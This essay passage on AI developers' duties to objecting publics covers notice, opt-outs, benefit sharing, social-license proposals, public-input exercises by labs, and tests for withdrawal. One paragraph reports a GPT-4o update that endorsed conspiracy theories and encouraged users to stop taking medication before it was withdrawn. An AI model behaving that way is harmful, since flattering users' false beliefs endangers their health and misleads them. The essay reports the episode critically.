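| Data centers on the November ballot | Varied; some measures preceded any project | Local voters | 40 of 41 measures went against data centers | Not applicable; voters decided |

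## What a developer owes short of withdrawal

Companies in the recent disputes rarely gave up everything that people objected to. OpenAI kept its Pentagon agreement but changed the wording, and Character.AI kept its app but ended open-ended chat for minors. Even a developer with good reason to go ahead may owe something to the people who object. The duties below run roughly from least to most demanding for the developer.

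| Duty | What the developer does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Give notice | Tells affected people, before launch, what the system will do | Very little |
| Publish reasons | Explains why it is going ahead despite the objections | Some privacy about its decisions |
| Consult | Asks affected people while their answers can still change the decision | Time, and perhaps its preferred design |
| Let non-users opt out | Leaves out people who ask | Completeness, and the cost of handling requests |
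| Compensate or share gains | Pays the people who bear the burden | Part of its revenue |
| Narrow the use | Drops the customers, places or functions that people object to most | The revenue from those |
| Pause on published conditions | Stops until a stated event occurs | All the revenue for a while |
| Withdraw | Ends the deployment | All the revenue, and much of the investment |

The order is approximate, since a generous payment can cost more than dropping a minor feature. The duties also burden users, and those near the bottom of the table usually burden them most.

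### From notice to withdrawal

Google posts a list of the places its Street View cars are about to photograph. Such notice has to reach people who aren't customers, which the care.data leaflet largely failed to do. A developer of hiring software doesn't know who will apply for its customers' jobs, so it can notify applicants only by requiring employers to tell them.

When a developer publishes its reasons for a decision, outsiders can check whether the decision fits them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that after asking people how its models should behave, the company adopted some of the changes they favored, deferred others, and rejected some on principle or because they were impractical. Critics can now cite those reasons when they challenge the company, although nothing obliges it to give good ones.

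Consulting the public achieves little once the company has signed the contracts. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that residents' input on AI in public spaces must come when a city commissions and buys a system, not only after it is running. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, consulted early enough in Toronto, where it wanted to build a district full of sensors. Its 2019 plan covered 190 acres. After months of public criticism, it agreed with the public agency in charge to limit the project to 12 acres and to drop its own scheme for governing the data. Residents had this influence partly because the agency could still reject the project. Sidewalk Labs abandoned it in 2020, citing economic uncertainty.

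Letting non-users opt out can satisfy objectors without taking the product away from everyone else. In 2010, before Google launched Street View in 20 German cities, it let residents ask to have their homes blurred. About 244,000 households, just under 3 percent, did so. More people may refuse when they lose nothing by refusing. *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026) describes an AI business-planning tool that people could use whether or not they let researchers study their data, and 18 of the 48 users refused. These were users deciding about research, but their refusals suggest that people who accept a take-it-or-leave-it offer may dislike some of its terms.

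An opt-out doesn't work for every product. Illustrators, for example, can't opt out of a general fall in their wages. Where an opt-out is possible, it has to be a usable one. A job applicant who refuses automated ranking needs a person to read her application and an assurance that the refusal won't count against her.

Mining companies have the most experience sharing gains. In an impact and benefit agreement, a company promises a nearby community, usually an Indigenous one, benefits such as jobs, training, contracts and money in return for its support. Under the Raglan Agreement of 1995, the mining company Falconbridge promised Inuit in northern Quebec 4.5 percent of a nickel mine's operating cash flow once the company had recovered its investment. Companies often keep such agreements secret, so other communities can't compare terms, and some agreements bar the community from opposing the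 mine later. The agreements are fairest where the community has a right to free, prior and informed consent, because it can then refuse the offer.

A town bargaining over a data center can negotiate in much the same way, but scattered illustrators have no council to sign an agreement for them. A company can still compensate a very large, scattered group once someone has drawn up a list. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, though the lawsuit forced the payment.

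Narrowing a deployment makes sense when people object to one separable part of a product. In October 2025 OpenAI stopped its video app Sora from generating likenesses of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful videos. The app remained available, so the change did not address the broader objection that no company should offer realistic fake video of anyone.

A pause needs a condition that outsiders can check. Microsoft, for example, made selling facial recognition to American police conditional on a national law. Evidence of harm can also be a condition. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system through which anyone affected, including a loan applicant who never chose the software, can report a bad experience. The administrator pools the reports and acts when a pattern appears. If a developer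 published which pattern of reports would make it stop a deployment, people could hold it to that.

Withdrawal can be quick when the fault is obvious. Dai and colleagues recall that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, about a week after releasing it. Users had complained that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI hadn't caught the problem before release, and Dai and colleagues note that complaints on social media reveal only the faults that make popular posts. That August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o itself from ChatGPT, but so many users protested that it restored the model for paying customers within days. People who rely on a product therefore deserve notice of its withdrawal, just as others deserve notice of its launch.

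### Proposals for an AI social license

Partners at Boston Consulting Group argued in several articles in 2021 and 2022 that companies should earn a social license before using AI widely. The first was *AI-at-Scale Hinges on Gaining a ‘Social License’*, in MIT Sloan Management Review. *Why AI Needs a Social License* (Candelon, Charme di Carlo and Mills, 2022) gives the fullest version of the argument. It defines the license as a common perception in society that a company has the right to use AI for specific purposes, and bases it on three pillars.

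The responsibility pillar requires people to see the algorithms as fair and transparent. The benefit pillar requires stakeholders to agree that the advantages at least match the costs. Under the social contract, people must trust the company with the technology and the data, and expect it to answer for the system's decisions. In *Society won't trust A.I. until business earns that trust*, a shorter version published the same month, the third pillar is simply trust. Its example is the contact-tracing apps of the COVID-19 pandemic, which failed in the United States although the technology worked, because people didn't trust companies and governments with data about their health and movements.

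Candelon and colleagues write that business must obtain "society's explicit approval" before deploying AI at scale. Taken literally, this means that a company that is refused must not deploy. They accept that society will sometimes say no, and mention a proposal early in the pandemic to merge patient databases across the European Union, which officials dropped because the benefits didn't clearly outweigh the loss of privacy. But their seven steps for winning a license, which include explaining costs and benefits, managing risk and retraining workers, don't cover what to do after a refusal.

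Their advice on conflicting demands also weakens the requirement. They say a company should identify the minimum conditions of its least influential stakeholders and the highest expectations of its most influential ones, and strike a balance between them. When the delivery company DHL introduced a pallet-sorting system, the minimum was that it should help employees without replacing them, and the maximum was the return shareholders wanted. This is sensible advice for avoiding trouble, but it is doubtful as ethics because the people with the least influence may have the most to lose.

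Deloitte's *AI and ethics* prefers the term "moral license". It bases trust on impact, contact and fair procedures, essentially the same factors as in the CSIRO model of mining. Deloitte's example is an "intelligent" hospital that tracks patients and visitors, helps with diagnoses and sends staff to emergencies. The hospital's developer would describe in plain statements what information leads to which decision, and whether a person or a machine makes it. It would rule out whatever is illegal or technically impossible, then work with community representatives to remove what they find unacceptable.

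That procedure gives people more say than a survey, because they can remove video tracking and keep the diagnostic tool. It is less helpful if they don't want an intelligent hospital at all. Deloitte acknowledges this possibility and suggests that early collaboration addresses it, but gives no rule for what to do if people keep refusing. Under its approach, the company would presumably redesign the system and ask again.

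In their World Economic Forum article, Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes apply the idea to data centers. They want developers to build local benefits into the design from the start, for example by using waste heat to warm homes. They call communities "stakeholders with leverage" but don't discuss what a developer should do when a town turns down a good offer. They treat refusal mainly as a source of delay that better design would prevent.

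These organizations have a financial interest in the answer. BCG and Deloitte sell advice to companies adopting AI, and the World Economic Forum gets much of its money from large companies. A note under the shorter BCG article discloses that some of the companies it mentions are current or past clients, and the longer one cites BCG's own emissions software as an example of openness. Advice on winning acceptance is easier to sell than advice on when to give up. But commercial interest can't fully explain the focus on winning acceptance, because academics make similar proposals. *Big Tech Corporations and AI* (Capasso and Umbrello, 2023) also presents the social license as a way to build trust and cooperation between technology companies and the public.

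A developer could fix these proposals by stating in advance which answer would make it stop. If no answer would, it should tell participants that they are advising on the design of a product it has already decided to launch.

### What the labs have asked the public

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a scale of how much power a company hands over to the public. At level 0 the company decides alone. At level 1 the public's answers inform the company, which interprets them as it likes. At level 2 a public process produces a complete decision that stands unless the company overrides it under rules fixed beforehand, and at level 3 the company can't override it. At level 4 certain events automatically trigger a binding process, and at level 5 the public process also controls when and how such decisions happen. Some contributors work for Meta, and the lead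 organization promotes public decision-making about AI, but the paper rates Anthropic's 2023 exercise and Meta's forums as level 1 at most.

In the Anthropic exercise, about 1,000 American adults wrote and voted on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes a sample meant to be representative by age, gender, income and region, but limited to people who had recently discussed generative AI and read news about it. In pilot tests without this screening, confused participants submitted irrelevant statements. The screening was reasonable for writing rules, but it left out many people who might object to chatbots but don't follow the news about them.

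Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organizers removed statements they judged hateful, duplicate, irrelevant or technically infeasible, and kept those with enough support in both of the opinion groups the software identified. The statement "AI should not give advice" failed for lack of agreement. Anthropic turned the surviving statements into training principles and used them to train a small test model. Ovadya and colleagues note that Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. The exercise began with the words "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", which assumed that there would be a chatbot.

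Successors to the exercise have been broader in some ways but have not given participants more power. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, thanks staff and external reviewers and lists several Claude models as authors. In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI offered grants for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, "within the bounds defined by the law". Ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, received $100,000 each, according to *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the grants covered only model behavior and that OpenAI encouraged questions without a simple yes or no answer. Such questions are a good way to learn about hard choices, but people asked whether a system should launch must be able to answer no.

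| Exercise | Who took part | What they did | Who decided what followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 US adults familiar with AI | Wrote and voted on a chatbot's rules | Anthropic |
| OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | 1,000 Americans | Ranked concerns about AI safety | OpenAI, which promised to consider and respond |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked sample replies | OpenAI, after internal review |
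| Six companies, November 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | Discussed how to use AI agents | Each company |
| Meta, November 2025 | 319 Americans | Discussed how AI glasses should work | Meta |

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that organizes public input on technology, found in *AI Risk Prioritization* that participants wanted regulation, which goes beyond a company's own rules and can only come from a government. In OpenAI's 2025 exercise, participants' rankings of replies agreed about 80 percent of the time with those of a model applying the company's published rules. But OpenAI never checked its proposed changes with the participants, and it acknowledged that taking part required English.

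The six-company forum covered AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants were more open to agents acting alone if a person gave final approval. Agents were already spreading when the Collective Intelligence Project announced in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that it was helping to convene the forum: "Deployment is happening right now".

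Meta's forum on AI glasses came closest to a verdict on a feature. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) ran it as a deliberative panel and surveyed participants before and after. Opposition to glasses that always process their surroundings and automatically determine when to capture something rose from 54.7 to 72.7 percent. The share who didn't know fell by 9.4 points, the share in the middle by 6.4 and the share in favor by 2.2. The rise in opposition therefore corresponds mostly to the drop in people without a firm view.

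That is informed opposition to a particular design, and bystanders' privacy was one of the main reasons for it. However, the proposal's wording ("my environment", "my involvement") put every participant in the position of the wearer. After deliberation, 63.2 percent of participants also opposed letting companies set the rules for using the glasses in public. By July 2026 Meta was testing a "super-sensing" prototype. It could fit what participants wanted if wearers can control it, but a level 1 forum doesn't oblige Meta to explain.

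None of these exercises let participants decide whether a company launched a product. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites earlier research which found that most participation projects inform or consult people without giving them control. *Going public* (2023), based on interviews with people in and around commercial labs, found little use of participation. One interviewee recalled an order to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

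Ovadya and colleagues think a company could go further. They imagine one that puts the release of a new model at level 2, where a public panel's decision stands unless the company uses its limited power to override it. Some critics would leave everything to governments, but Ovadya and colleagues reply that companies know their systems better and can act faster. This is a fair point, but the company would still choose the panel's question and perhaps pay its organizers. A refusal would be credible only if an independent body controlled both.

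### When the duty rises to withdrawal

A developer should withdraw a product only if no cheaper duty would answer the objection. Six tests help to show when that is so.

A developer should first consider how severe and reversible the harm is. A slight or temporary harm seldom justifies taking a product from people who want it, but later payments and apologies can't repair a harm that is severe and permanent. The developer should also consider whether opponents can avoid the effects, and owes them an opt-out if one works. Ovadya and colleagues use similar conditions to decide when a company should hand a decision to a democratic process: the decision affects third parties, they have no reasonable way to escape those effects, and the stakes are large enough to justify the trouble.

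Whether a developer should explain a deployment or stop it depends on how well informed the opposition is. Meta's glasses forum suggests that objections don't always disappear once people know more.

A pause is enough if a public body can decide the matter soon, for example if a legislature will vote in six months. If no public body is likely to act, a pause has no natural end, and the company has to decide for itself whether the complaint is strong enough to justify withdrawal.

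The remaining tests concern the downsides of withdrawing. People who would lose the benefit may be worse off than those who object, which favors narrowing the deployment or offering compensation instead. The case for withdrawal is also weaker if a rival would offer the same service, but only when the aim is to prevent harm.

Severe, unavoidable effects and informed opposition together create a presumption in favor of withdrawal, which the answers to the other tests may reduce to a pause or a narrower product. The tests are not added up into a score. Suppose one company makes an app that tutors twelve-year-olds in mathematics, and most parents tell pollsters they dislike the idea. Another company makes software that analyzes call-center workers' faces and voices and sends managers a daily score for each worker's emotions, and most of the workers oppose it.

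| Test | Tutoring app | Emotion scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility | Probably mild, though a lost year of learning is hard to make up | Lost pay or jobs, which deleting the scores won't restore |
| Can the opposed avoid it? | Yes, unless a school requires it | Only by leaving the job |
| How informed are they? | Unevenly; nobody has long-term results | Well informed about the work, less so about the software's accuracy |
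| Can a public body decide soon? | A school board can | Perhaps; some governments have acted |
| Who loses the benefit? | Children whose parents can't afford a tutor | Mainly employers |
| Does abstaining change anything? | Little, since rivals offer similar apps | Something, if few rivals sell it |

The tutoring company doesn't have to withdraw its app, but it owes parents notice of what the app records and the reasons for launching it. It should also support an equally good alternative for children whose parents refuse, and keep the app out of compulsory lessons until a school board has voted.

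The case against emotion scoring is much stronger. Even a fairly accurate system would mislead managers if it were used to detect something rare. Suppose that on a given day 20 of 1,000 workers are hostile to customers, and the software correctly classifies 90 percent of the hostile workers and 90 percent of the others. It flags 18 of the hostile workers and 98 of the other 980, so about 84 percent of the flags are wrong. The European Union has banned most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Where the practice remains lawful, the developer should stop selling individual scores.

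Reasonable people could still dispute both verdicts. A parent may believe that children who get answers on demand never learn to struggle with a problem, and that the damage is lasting. She would rate the app's harm as severe, and a trial of a few months could not refute her. She may also doubt that refusing the app protects her child if the teacher speeds up because everyone else has it. A parent who can't pay for a tutor might answer that her own child is already falling behind, and that waiting for long-term evidence would use up his school years.

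The dispute over emotion scoring depends partly on what counts as being able to avoid it. An employer may say that workers know the conditions when they take the job and can leave. That argument is stronger in a city with many employers than in a town with one, and it is weaker still for workers hired before the software arrived. Some workers might want a version that detects abusive callers or warns of burnout, if managers never saw individual results. The developer could offer that version to a workforce that voted for it by secret ballot, but the software would still analyze the voices of workers who voted against it.
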